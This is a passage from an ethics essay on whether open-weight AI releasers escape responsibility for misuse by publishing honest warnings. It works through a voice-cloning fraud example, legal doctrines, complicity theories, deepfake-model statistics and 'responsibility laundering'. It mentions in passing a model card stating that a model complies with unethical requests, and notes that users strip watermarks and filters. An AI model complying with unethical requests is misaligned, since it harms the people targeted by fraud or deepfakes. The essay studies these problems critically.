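The best argument for disclosure, as far as outsiders are concerned, is that a warning can protect the pensioner even if she never sees it. If the firm learns that customers can strip out the watermark, it may check every speaker's consent before generating audio. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that developers who modify a model may be unable to identify or reduce its risks without enough information about it. The original developer cannot predict every modification.

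On this argument, the warning is a precaution, and the pensioner has not waived anything. The argument also suggests that the company owes candour partly to her, since she is harmed if it conceals the weakness of its watermark and a conscientious firm builds an unsafe app as a result. But a warning protects her only to the extent that it changes what deployers do. Williams and colleagues do not regard information as sufficient, and they expect that regulation will need to require original developers to reduce the risks of later modification.

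Prescription drug law has a rule that resembles this argument. Under the *learned-intermediary* rule, a manufacturer fulfills its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor rather than the patient. The duty to inform the patient then "devolves on the health-care provider", according to an authoritative summary of the law quoted by the California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*.

*Himes* also shows that the patient's own choice still matters. Boranian (2024), a lawyer, explains that a patient whose doctor received too weak a warning need not always prove that a stronger warning would have changed the prescription. She can instead prove that the doctor would have passed that warning on and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment. The rule works because the doctor examines the patient, owes her a duty of care, and gives her the chance to refuse.

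The firm does none of this for the pensioner. It doesn't know she exists, and she cannot choose whether the app is available. The speech company might warn the public directly, for example by advising families to agree on a password for emergencies. That could prevent some frauds, but it would not give her a say in whether she is exposed to the risk.

Suppliers of raw materials resemble releasers more closely, because they too supply businesses whose customers they never meet. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), a California Supreme Court case, William Webb sued a supplier of raw asbestos for failing to warn him about products made with it. He had worked with asbestos pipe and developed mesothelioma, a cancer, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation, and a jury awarded him $900,000 against the supplier. The court held that a supplier can discharge its duty to warn the eventual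 users by warning its immediate buyer, or by selling to a buyer that it knows is or should be aware of the danger, provided that it also reasonably relies on the buyer to pass the warning on.

The supplier lost because the court found that the record did not show it had "actually and reasonably relied" on its buyer to warn people like Webb, according to the American Law Institute's *California Adopts Restatement's Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine*. This condition seriously weakens the rule as a defense of open releases. A company that supplies weights to a few hospitals it has vetted might reasonably rely on them. But if it publishes the weights to everyone, it relies on strangers, knowing that some may be fraudsters.

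The pensioner is more like a bystander than like a patient or a worker handling asbestos. The leading California case on bystanders is the state Supreme Court's *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969). Sandra Elmore was driving a six-week-old Rambler station wagon when sparks flew from beneath it and it swerved across the road into another car. Expert evidence suggested that a defective drive shaft had come loose. Elmore and Anna May Waters, whose car she hit, sued the manufacturer and the dealer, but the trial court dismissed their cases before the jury could decide them.

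The Supreme Court reversed this and held that injured bystanders, like buyers, can recover from the manufacturer and the dealer without proving negligence. It thought bystanders should, if anything, have greater protection, because a buyer can at least inspect a car and choose a reputable make. It also relied on earlier decisions in which courts refused to let manufacturers define their own responsibility for defective products.

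The pensioner would not win her case by relying on *Elmore*, which concerned physical injuries from a defect, whereas the speech model worked as intended and she lost money. But the court's reason for protecting bystanders fully applies to her. The firm could have read the model card, tested the model and chosen another, and she had no such opportunity. Her ignorance of the warning therefore strengthens her claim to protection by other means.

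### How much a warning can achieve: an invented example

As an invented example, suppose that people set up 100 risky deployments of an open-weight model. Ninety are careless and harm five people each, and the other ten are malicious and harm 100 people each. A candid warning leads 60 of the careless deployers to make their systems safe but does not change what the other deployers do.

| Deployments | People harmed without the warning | People harmed with the warning |
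|---|---|---|
| Careless | 450 | 150 |
| Malicious | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,450 | 1,150 |

The warning reforms two-thirds of the careless deployers and spares 300 people, which is a strong reason to publish it. But total harm falls by only about a fifth, and 1,000 of the 1,150 remaining victims are harmed by people the warning could not influence. Stopping three of the malicious deployments would spare as many people as the warning does.

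A warning could also cause harm. If its description of the watermark's weakness attracted three more malicious deployers, they would harm another 300 people and cancel the benefit. The releaser might avoid this by giving deployers the protective advice without the details that help an attacker.

If none of the deployers were malicious, the warning would prevent two-thirds of the harm. Disclosure should therefore protect outsiders most when a model's main danger is honest error, as with a medical chatbot that gives unreliable advice, and least when the model is dangerous because it does exactly what a wrongdoer wants.

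The theories of risk also differ in how they treat the 300 people. In a calculation of net benefit, sparing them counts in favour of releasing the model with a warning rather than without one. A contractualist can agree that the warning was necessary, but won't accept that sparing the 300 justifies the danger to the 1,150. Each of the 1,150 can still ask whether the company could have reduced that danger in some other way at a reasonable cost.

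### Evidence from image models

The clearest evidence about outsiders comes from open-weight image generators and the people whose likenesses they copy. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 model versions tagged "Celebrity" by their creators on Civitai, a site for sharing such models and modified versions of them. Almost all were meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. By the end of 2024, users had downloaded the tagged versions 14.9 million times.

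The researchers also manually classified 15,349 versions of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,000 were meant to imitate real people, and 96% of those imitated women. None of the model cards they examined indicated that the people depicted had consented. Not all of the targets were famous. One person tagged as an Instagram celebrity had fewer than 10,000 followers.

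*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) also supports the scale of these figures. It covers more than 230,000 models from Civitai, most of them adapters, which are small add-ons that change what a larger model produces. About 15% of the adapters, or roughly 33,000, copied the likenesses of particular people, close to the number that Hawkins and colleagues found through tags. Among 40 million images on the site, the share rated unsuitable for general viewing rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024, although many of those images do not depict real people.

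These figures do not measure the number of victims. Someone may download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of images, and can do so on a personal computer where researchers cannot see. Hawkins and colleagues therefore do not estimate how many abusive images people produced. Some pictures of celebrities are harmless, and only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", though creators had reason to hide sexual purposes because Civitai prohibits suggestive depictions of real people. Both datasets stop around the end of 2024, so they do not show how the problem has developed since.

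Little of this looks like the work of deployers who would have acted differently if warned. A person who trains a model on pictures of a named woman knows whom it will depict. Training may take as few as 20 images and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. One user had uploaded 975 such models. Others may have been thoughtless fans, and a reminder about consent might have dissuaded some of the 1,397 users who had uploaded just one.

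Stability AI made users accountable for their images, but this could not give the women depicted any say. Site rules have not reliably protected them either. Hugging Face prohibits content published without the consent of the people it represents, but the researchers still found almost 200 deepfake models there. Civitai had more success with models designed to produce sexual images of children, blocking 400 attempted uploads. Some creators of deepfake models warned users against making or publishing explicit images, but they described no filters or other measures to stop anyone who ignored the warning.

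## Whether a later actor's choice relieves the releaser

Even if no warning can remove the pensioner's claim, a defender of the speech company can reply that it is a claim against the fraudster, who chose to steal from her. The company did not ask him to, has never heard of him and prohibits what he did. Many people feel that a free choice like his relieves the company of responsibility for the result.

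### The legal rule on intervening agents

An intervening agent is a person whose free choice comes between an earlier act and the harm. In the best-known statement of the rule about such people, quoted by Bazargan-Forward (2016) in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* holds that the law normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility when a second person intervenes freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts. The second person must not be acting together with the first, and must either intend the harm or recklessly risk it.

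The fraudster meets all of these conditions, but the firm may not. It built its app freely and deliberately but did not intend any fraud, so whether it meets them depends on whether it was reckless. If it read that customers could strip out the watermark and still launched without consent checks, it probably was reckless, partly because it had been warned. If it added sensible checks and a fraudster got round them, it was not reckless, and the company can't use the firm's conduct as an excuse. A warning therefore strengthens this defence only when a deployer ignores it.

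The rule also has limits. Bazargan-Forward notes that Anglo-American law accepts versions of it in criminal cases and in tort, the law of compensation for wrongs. But the same legal tradition punishes people who help others commit crimes. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, cites an English statute of 1861 under which courts can try and punish anyone who aids a serious offence as if they had committed it. Kaiserman wants to abolish accomplice liability, but the statute shows that the law does not always treat the last free choice as the only one that counts.

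Hart and Honoré defended their rule by arguing that free human actions have a special kind of cause, the agent. Bazargan-Forward thinks critics have answered that defence. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish described the intuition behind the rule as ingrained in how people see the world, but admitted that its origin was "a bit mysterious".

### Why the excuse is incomplete

In 1985 the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that intervening agents have no special power to reduce anyone else's responsibility. Two cases from the philosopher Alex Kaiserman support him. In both, a man plants a bomb outside a house and lights the fuse, which goes out. In one case, another enemy of the householder walks past and relights it. In the other, lightning does. The bomber seems equally responsible for the householder's death in both cases, though less responsible than if his own flame had reached the bomb.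 Lightning makes no choices, so the passer-by's free choice can't be what reduces the bomber's responsibility.

Zimmerman tentatively suggested that other people's actions often reduce our responsibility because they are hard to foresee and control. Kaiserman prefers to say that the bomber contributed less to the death, since lighting the fuse was not enough to cause it. On either explanation, the speech company is somewhat less responsible, because publishing weights is not enough to empty anyone's bank account and the company does not control what the fraudster does. But on Zimmerman's explanation, the company's responsibility is reduced less when misuse is easier to predict, and a company that describes the fraud in its model card has already predicted it.

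Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that one person can be fully to blame for a killing that another freely commits. In his example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and knows that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, whose death Omar believes was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, 80% confident that Omar will take revenge, and Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone. Blomberg says that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing, just as he would be if he had fired a gun himself with an 80% chance of killing Mouzone, and that Omar is fully to blame as well.

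Stringer's only contribution is a true statement, so honesty towards the person who acts next is not enough to clear someone. But Stringer wanted the killing, unlike the company, which doesn't want the fraud. Blomberg finds it plausible that people who bring about another's wrongdoing through recklessness or negligence are responsible for it and blameworthy, though to a lesser degree. He also allows that the law might have policy reasons for its rule that don't apply to morality.

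Bazargan-Forward discusses people in this milder category. In one of his cases, a woman lends her car to someone she knows will use it in an illegal street race, and the driver seriously injures a pedestrian. In another, an employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer, and a vandal takes it for a destructive joyride. The lender and the employee are both accountable in the sense that the victims may demand compensation from them. That right matters most when the person who did the damage has escaped, as a telephone fraudster usually has.

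Bazargan-Forward also argues that the vandal wrongs the employee by using the keys, because this makes the employee a contributor to damage he never wanted. The employee cannot wrong the vandal in the same way. If Bazargan-Forward is right, the fraudster wrongs the speech company as well as the pensioner, and the company can reasonably say that the fraudster should pay before it does. But it can't say that it owes nothing, because the fraudster wrongs the company in this way only by making it accountable.

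This reasoning applies only if the first act was wrong because of the risk it created. It is not wrong to lend a car to a careful driver who unexpectedly decides to race it, or to release a model when the reasons and precautions are good enough.

Because the company published the model to everyone, its release could lead to more victims than most individual fraudsters could, even if it adds little risk through each criminal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the release makes a particular criminal one percentage point more likely to attempt a voice scam, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. The release then adds a risk of one in 1,000 through him, while his own attempt creates a risk of one in ten. A defender might therefore call the company's act far less dangerous than his. But if 50,000 criminals are in his position, the release can be expected to produce 50 additional victims.

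### Contribution, foresight and shared purpose

Theories of complicity address the responsibility of people who take part in or assist wrongs that others commit. They differ on what makes someone complicit, which matters for releasers because they usually make some contribution and have some foresight but rarely share the wrongdoer's purpose.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz bases complicity primarily on purpose. So many Allied aircraft firebombed Dresden that hardly any airman made a difference to the destruction, but Kutz holds each airman accountable for intentionally taking part in what they did together. On this view, the speech company is not complicit in the fraud because it did not join a plan to defraud anyone. A developer who advertised the same model on a forum for scammers and helped them tune it would be complicit, even if they could have committed the fraud without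 his help.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), require a contribution instead. Someone can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong, whether or not she wants it to happen. They judge how much blame she deserves by multiplying her responsibility for her own act by the badness of the wrong and the size of her contribution, then adding an amount if she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The speech company doesn't share that purpose, so nothing is added, but its blame is still above zero unless it contributed nothing.

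Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong can sometimes be justified. One of their main examples is the aid agencies that fed refugees from Rwanda in camps where the perpetrators of the genocide held power. An agency could contribute to something terrible and still be right to stay, because people would starve if it left. A releaser with an important purpose could use the same defence, but it would be conceding that it contributed to the harm and arguing that the release was worth it, rather than claiming that the harm was somebody else's doing.

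Foresight is harder to assess than purpose, because releasers usually foresee a kind of harm and not a particular crime. The woman who lends her car knows who will race it, while the speech company knows only that someone will probably use its model for fraud. This difference matters because the lender could refuse this borrower. But the company can't refuse anyone because it chose a form of release open to everyone, so its ignorance of the fraudster's identity is hardly an independent excuse.

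### Responsibility as a fixed quantity

The final step in the argument for discharge is that if the recipients are responsible, the releaser is not. This treats responsibility like a pie, where whatever one person takes, the others cannot have. Kaiserman, developing a point of Zimmerman's, calls this the "pie fallacy". On his account, how responsible someone is for an outcome depends on how strongly their action contributed to it, how freely they acted and what they could foresee. None of these depends on whether another person is also responsible.

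Kaiserman illustrates this with assassins. If one assassin fires a lethal shot, he is fully responsible for the death. If a second assassin fires an equally lethal shot at the same moment, the first has done exactly what he did before and is just as responsible. If the victim is so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him, each assassin contributes only part of the cause and is somewhat less responsible. But the first assassin's responsibility would be reduced by the same amount if the second gun had fallen off a shelf and gone off.

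It is hard to believe that responsibility is a fixed quantity, because a supplier's share would then shrink when its customers behaved worse. Suppose there are 100 units of responsibility for the pensioner's loss, and that without a warning the fraudster has 50, the company 30 and the firm 20. A warning makes the firm's carelessness worse, so its share rises to 40. If the fraudster keeps his 50, the company's share must fall to 10, even though its training, testing and reasons for publishing haven't changed. The company could reduce its share further by attracting more reckless deployers.

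Warning the firm may still reduce the company's responsibility because of what the company itself has done. It has fulfilled its duty to inform and shown some concern for the people at risk, and it may have made the fraud less likely. These are good reasons to blame it less, and they would apply equally if the firm had heeded the warning and the fraudster had succeeded anyway.

Compensation, unlike blame, normally has a fixed total. If the pensioner lost $20,000 and the firm repays all of it, she cannot ask the company for another $20,000. Lawsuits often end by dividing a sum of money among the defendants, which may be why it seems natural to picture blame as a pie. But a company that owes her no money may still owe her an explanation or an apology, and may still deserve blame.

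### Disclosure as proof of foresight

After a candid warning, neither the company that wrote it nor the firm that used the model can claim ignorance of the risk, and the firm's carelessness becomes more serious. For some dangers, the warning adds little evidence of what the company knew, since a company that advertises voice cloning obviously knows that its model clones voices. But if the company hadn't published the result of its watermark test, outsiders might never have learned what it knew.

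This seems to put a candid company in a worse position than an ignorant one, but that depends on why the ignorant company didn't know the risks.

| What the company did | In its favour | Still open to criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Released a model with a danger that no careful developer would have found | It had no way to recognise the risk | Only what it does after learning of the danger |
| Did not test the watermark, although a careful developer would have | It did not knowingly endanger anyone | It failed to find out, so nobody downstream could prepare |
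| Tested the watermark, found it weak and kept quiet | It investigated | It withheld facts that deployers needed |
| Tested the watermark, found it weak and said so | It investigated and informed | Whether it should have fixed the weakness or held the model back |

If publishing was justified despite the weak watermark, the candid company clearly behaved better than the one that never tested. It tested the watermark and disclosed the weakness, as both companies should have done.

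The comparison is closer if publishing was not justified. The candid company then knowingly took an unacceptable risk, which is recklessness, whereas the company that never tested was merely negligent. People usually judge recklessness more harshly, and here they would be right to judge the candid company's decision to publish more harshly. But the untested release also left honest deployers unable to protect anyone. And if the company avoided testing because it suspected what it would find, its ignorance is no better than knowledge. Ignorance of the risks is therefore clearly preferable to knowledge only when nobody was at fault for it.

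If critics treat every frank model card as an admission of guilt, companies will learn to test less and write vaguely. Judging a releaser by what a careful developer would have known, whether or not the releaser wrote it down, avoids this problem. A company then doesn't escape blame by failing to test, or take on more by publishing risks it should have known about anyway.

### Responsibility and control

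Dries Buytaert's principle that responsibility follows control is the most considered defence of releasers that does not treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided among the people involved. Buytaert compares open weights with Drupal, his own web-publishing software. If someone uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website, he holds the site's owner responsible, because the owner controls the content. The Drupal project is responsible for what it controls, such as keeping a reported security flaw private while it prepares a fix and then telling site owners to upgrade, but it is not responsible for the fraud merely because the fraudster used its code.

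Applied to AI, the principle makes deployers responsible for a great deal. A model can propose deleting a database, but whether the data is lost depends on what permissions the product's builder granted, whether a person must approve the action, and whether anyone can undo it. The releaser controls none of this. It would be unreasonable to blame the releaser for a deployer's decision to let a model act without supervision, at least if the releaser had described the model's reliability honestly.

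Buytaert's principle still leaves releasers with some responsibility, since he accepts that they control the testing and the decision to publish. In the voice-cloning case, the company controlled both the watermark's strength and the choice to release. Under his principle, it is therefore responsible for those decisions, and a warning cannot excuse them.

His comparison with drinking and driving also favours the pensioner more than he might intend. Drunk drivers are responsible for their actions, but in many American states a bar that serves a visibly intoxicated customer can also be liable if that customer later hurts someone, even though the customer chose to drive. The comparison is imperfect because a releaser can't identify fraudsters the way a bartender can identify drunk customers. A closer equivalent would be a bar that leaves bottles outside for anyone to take, with a notice warning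 against drink-driving.

If, under the principle, only control at the moment of harm mattered, a company could reduce its responsibility by giving its control away. We don't judge drunk drivers this way. A drunk driver may have little control at the wheel, but he had plenty when he started drinking. A releaser similarly had control until it published the weights.

Buytaert would let governments block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He does not count fraud as catastrophic. The speech model clearly does not meet that standard for blocking, but this shows only that the government should not stop the company from publishing it. The company could still be wrong to publish it.

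The same distinction applies to a proposal by Eiras, Petrov and colleagues in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024). They recommend that developers not be liable for improper or illegal use of their models, provided the models do not encourage it. They make an exception for developers who use training data, or produce models, that they know or should suspect to be illegal. Their main reason is that legal uncertainty could suppress open development, whose benefits they think outweigh its added risks.

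That may be a good reason for a legal exemption, but it does not show that an exempt developer has done nothing wrong, and Eiras and colleagues do not claim that it does. They ask developers to consider, before starting work, whether to build the model at all, and to run safety tests and document the results, though they want all this to remain voluntary. They also accept that some harms will be impossible to prevent and call for society to support the victims. Under the exemption, the pensioner bears her own loss if nobody sets up that support.

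Their assessment of fraud is less convincing for cases like the pensioner's. They rate existing safeguards against large-scale financial fraud as "excellent", but they also estimate that defrauding an individual, as happened to her, takes only low to medium skill and resources. The hundreds of millions of dollars that Americans reported losing to AI-related scams in 2025 could have come from many such cases, without any single large operation.

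### How developers explain their own position

*Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eleven people involved in an open-source deepfake project about how they thought about its ethics. The software replaces one person's face with another's in a video. The project's leaders state publicly that it is not for unethical uses, and they ban from their forums anyone who asks for help making pornography, but they knew that people used it for such purposes anyway.

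Many participants appealed to what the free software movement calls "Freedom 0", the freedom to run a program for any purpose. One leader said that because the project was free software, "we can't do anything about that". Widder and colleagues point out that he did not mention his own part in choosing the licence that took away this control.

Others argued that tools are neutral. One compared the project to a paint manufacturer, whom nobody would blame for an offensive painting, and several mentioned Photoshop. The comparison is strongest for tools with many uses, few of them harmful, and weaker when a tool's design makes some uses much easier than others. One participant accepted that design can have this effect. He thought built-in restrictions would deter many people who wanted to make abusive pornography, since most of them cared only about the result and could not program, though very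 good programmers would still get past the restrictions.

The leaders had considered a filter for pornographic content and a watermark, but decided against both because they expected users to remove them. They also feared that annoyed users would copy the code and start a rival version with no ethical rules. The second reason is stronger because it concerns how restrictions would affect the total harm, while the first shows only that restrictions would be imperfect. Widder later suggested, in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?*, judging restrictions as security engineers judge defences, by whether they make harmful uses less likely or more difficult. He noted that a licence might not deter anonymous users but could deter companies, whose lawyers read it.

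The claim that the developers could do nothing is difficult to reconcile with one leader's account. He sometimes learned from automatic crash reports that people were using the software to make pornography. He told the interviewer that he tried not to read that part, because the reports helped him improve the program. He conceded that one could argue he should ban those users as soon as he saw what they were doing.

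Eleven men from a single project can't represent open-source developers in general, and Widder and colleagues chose this project partly because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics. In a broader survey of people who work on natural language processing, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), 59% agreed that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. The figure was 74% among women and 53% among men. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) rounds the overall result to "about half", but it was a clear if modest majority. The question didn't specify how easy the misuse had to be or address whether a warning would make a difference.

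More researchers express concern about misuse than act on it. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on deliberate misuse with 48 complete responses. 77% of respondents considered the problem somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, the most common answer was that they took no steps (31.8%).

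### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

The deepfake developers also argued that misuse was inevitable. One said "This genie's out of the bottle", and another maintained that people who had probably used the software to try to influence an election would otherwise have found a different app. If that is true, the release made no difference. A speech company can make the same argument about the pensioner. Evidence can test this argument, unlike the appeal to neutral tools.

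Marginal risk is the right measure for it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. For the speech model, an analyst would:

1. describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. establish how much voice fraud happens without open models;
3. list the existing defences, such as banks' checks on unusual payments;
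4. look for evidence that the model adds to the danger, perhaps by needing shorter recordings;
5. estimate how easily people could develop new defences;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. This is a reason to doubt confident claims of danger, and equally to doubt confident claims that the misuse was inevitable, since someone who says "they would have used another app" has usually skipped the same steps.

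In their own assessments, they judged the marginal risk of open models low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop and face-swapping programs already existed, but open image models let people with no expertise produce such images of a chosen person, and users could easily remove the safeguards. So for the harm that most worried the deepfake developers, later open models did make things worse than earlier tools had.

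Hawkins and colleagues counted tens of thousands of models imitating real people on one website by the end of 2024, which fits the second assessment. The first assessment is out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real improvement in exploiting software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Mythos is a closed model, so this does not measure what any open release adds, but it means a releaser cannot rely on a comparison from 2024. More recent releasers, including OpenAI for gpt-oss and Thinking Machines Lab for Inkling, have made their own comparisons, but mostly for a few severe dangers and not for everyday fraud.

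Even an accurate finding of low marginal risk can mislead when many releasers rely on it. Suppose ten companies publish speech models one after another, and each model raises successful voice fraud by 5% over the previous level. Each company can truthfully call its own addition small, yet fraud ends up about 63% higher than at the start. The baseline is partly a product of earlier releases. Kapoor and colleagues count face-swapping software among the tools that existed before open image models, citing the study of the deepfake project. That project's developers had excused their work by pointing to tools already available, and later developers could then point to software like theirs.

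It is also unclear how far a substitute reduces responsibility after the event. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed that a person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's action. If four other models would have served the fraudster equally well, *N* is 4 and the speech company's degree of responsibility is one-fifth. Kaiserman objects that this formula repeats the pie fallacy. It makes each of two assassins who fire lethal shots together only half responsible, though each has done everything a lone killer does.

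The two views can both be partly right if they apply to different questions. Before publication, the company has to decide whether to release, and four equally good substitutes give it an excellent reason to expect little additional harm. After the fraud, the pensioner wants to know who contributed to it, and the fraudster used this company's model rather than a substitute. A company that could show that the substitutes were just as good, free and easy to use would have a strong defence of its decision. That defence would rest on the evidence about the substitutes, and the company could have offered it without publishing any warning.

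## Responsibility laundering: whether an honest caveat can hide responsibility

A warning can make the speech company's responsibility harder to see without reducing it. This is responsibility laundering, which Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering. They compare it with money laundering, in which criminals mix illicit cash with a legitimate business's income so that all of it looks legal.

### The department chair

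Their main example is a department chair at the fictional Cheese State University. She controls the curriculum and wants to abolish the study of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly believed was released when things burn. She could cut the courses herself, but the phlogistologists would be furious. So she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows want the same thing, and when the phlogistologists complain, she replies that the committee decided.

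On Rubel and colleagues' definition, an agent launders her agency when all of the following are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some domain.
2. She ensures that another person, process or thing has some causal responsibility in that domain.
3. She ascribes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what it does, either openly or by implication.
4. By doing so, she obscures the extent of her own causal responsibility.
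5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for events for which she is morally responsible.

The chair meets all five conditions. Even if abolishing the courses was a good decision, her colleagues can't ask for her real reasons, and this is the deeper problem. She seems to owe them only an explanation of why she set up a committee. In a variant of the case, the chair can again predict the vote, but she delegates because she believes in democratic governance. She doesn't launder responsibility, because she really does owe her colleagues only an explanation of why she set up the committee.

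### Facebook's advertising and Uber's driver app

In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook let advertisers target a category called "Jew hater", which Facebook's software had generated from users' profiles. The category had just over 2,200 members, too few for an effective advertisement, so the system suggested adding other categories, such as "Second Amendment". Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, said that the company had "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way".

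Rubel and colleagues don't doubt her, but they judge that Facebook laundered its agency. Her answer drew attention to the algorithm and away from the company's decision to sell advertising with as little human oversight as possible. They add that this would be laundering even if Facebook had fulfilled all its other duties.

Rubel and colleagues find responsibility laundering in only some of Uber's practices. Its app reminds drivers when they are close to an earnings goal and offers them the next ride before the current one ends. Rubel and colleagues don't count these features as laundering, because Uber has openly described them as incentives, though critics call them manipulative. The app also draws drivers to an area by predicting "surge" fares, which are higher because passengers outnumber drivers. If enough drivers respond, the surge disappears and they earn ordinary fares. Travis Kalanick,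 then Uber's chief executive, said of such fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering, because Uber designed the arrangement that Kalanick described as outside its control.

The contrast favours candid releasers, since a company can avoid laundering responsibility by being open about what it does, even if the practice is dubious. The deepfake project leader who said that nobody could do anything about misuse of free software was closer to Kalanick, because the project had chosen its own licence.

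### The conditions applied to a candid caveat

Suppose the speech company candidly discloses the known risks and a fraudster then robs the pensioner. The company is morally responsible here because it controlled the training, the testing and the decision to publish. By publishing the weights, it also ensured that other people's choices would help explain what happened next.

Depending on its wording, a caveat may ascribe morally relevant qualities to the people who deploy the model. "Deployers are responsible for safe use" implies that deployers are informed, competent and in control, while a bare table of test results does not.

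It is harder to show that the company obscures its own role. A company that reports how often testers removed its watermark has published what a launderer would want to hide. It can still claim that it never intended the fraud, but it can't claim, as Sandberg did, that it never anticipated it. If its role is plain to see, the company may still be to blame for releasing the model recklessly, but not for laundering responsibility.

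But a releaser could fully meet the standard for candid disclosure without mentioning how its own choices helped create the risk.

An honest caveat can hide responsibility by describing misuse as the user's act alone. "Malicious users may impersonate other people" describes a real danger, but it leaves out the company's choice to build a model that can copy a stranger from a short recording. About a fifth of the 265 documents that Gao and colleagues analysed mentioned malicious use or misuse, often in brief bullet points, which are useful but list only what other people do.

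A caveat can also hide responsibility by omitting the decision to release. "Because the weights are open, we cannot prevent misuse" is accurate once the weights are out, but it presents their openness as a fact of nature, much as Kalanick presented surge prices. One document in Gao and colleagues' sample warns that the model "will be highly compliant to any requests, even unethical ones". This is very frank about the risk but leaves out who made the model so compliant, and why.

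A caveat can also imply that recipients can manage risks that they can't. Of the recommendations to downstream developers that Gao and colleagues found, about 44% were to assess the risks of their own application or fine-tune the model further. The two-person firm can check consent in its own app, but it can't stop a fraudster from running the weights at home, so a caveat that "deployers must prevent impersonation" overstates what the firm can do.

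A developer might copy such a sentence from a template without meaning to hide anything. Rubel and colleagues leave open how far laundering must be intentional, though they think their definition allows for inadvertent cases.

Even a caveat that obscures the company's role is not laundering if the company later accounts for itself properly. Whether it does depends largely on how it answers when the pensioner asks why the company released the model. If it replies "we warned everyone", it hasn't explained the release, just as the chair didn't explain the cut by talking about the committee.

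### A caveat that explains the decision

The company could instead write: "Testers removed the watermark in half their attempts, and we expect some people to use this model for fraud. We considered offering it only through our own servers or restricting it to licensed voices. We chose to publish the weights because people who have lost their voices need to use the model offline."

This caveat gives the pensioner reasons she can dispute. She can ask whether offline use matters that much, or why the company didn't give the weights only to clinics. If those reasons are poor, the company is to blame for a poor decision, but it has at least not hidden it. The reasons may also be false. If the company really published the weights to attract investors, the caveat hides its responsibility better than a vague one would, because it looks like a full account.

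A criminal case that Rubel and colleagues discuss supports asking for reasons as well as warnings. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after referring to his score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The developer had made clear that it did not design COMPAS for sentencing. The state's supreme court required reports that include such scores to carry warnings about their limitations. It also required judges to support their sentences with independent factors, and barred them from using the scores to set the length of a sentence. Rubel and colleagues think these rules kept responsibility with the judge. They argue that a judge who merely wrote that he agreed with the score would have laundered his agency, even if he had deliberated properly in private.

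Some releasers believe that no company should control a powerful technology. If they are sincere, they resemble the democratic chair and don't have to explain every way people use the model. But they still have to explain the delegation itself, which is their decision to publish.

### Ethics washing, responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

*Ethics washing* means presenting one's conduct as more ethical than it is, usually to win trust or avoid regulation. A company that exaggerates its safety testing is ethics washing. Responsibility laundering differs in that it misleads people about whose conduct it was. A company that says "This model is dangerous, and users alone are responsible for it" does not make itself look more ethical, but it could still be laundering its responsibility.

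In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that if a machine changes its own rules as it learns, nobody may have enough control over it to be responsible for what it does. He called this a *responsibility gap*. One of his examples is a toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home. If the gap is real, nobody has any responsibility to launder. But Rubel and colleagues point out that a manufacturer would be using the idea of a gap to launder its agency if it sold the toy without fully testing it and then said that nobody could have predicted the injury.

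*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) supports their suspicion, arguing that autonomous systems often only seem to create such gaps. Developers' decisions, including how much supervision they expect from users, can change how responsible each party is. The pensioner's case has no gap in any event, since the model did what the fraudster told it to.

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, describe it as excessive responsibility placed on the human operator nearest to an automated system. This can happen even when nobody has hidden anything. After an open release, the honest firm is the most likely to be blamed in this way, because the public can see its app and the releaser told it in the model card to prevent misuse.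 The fraudster is not in a crumple zone, since he deserves the blame he gets.

### Whether warnings move blame in observers' eyes

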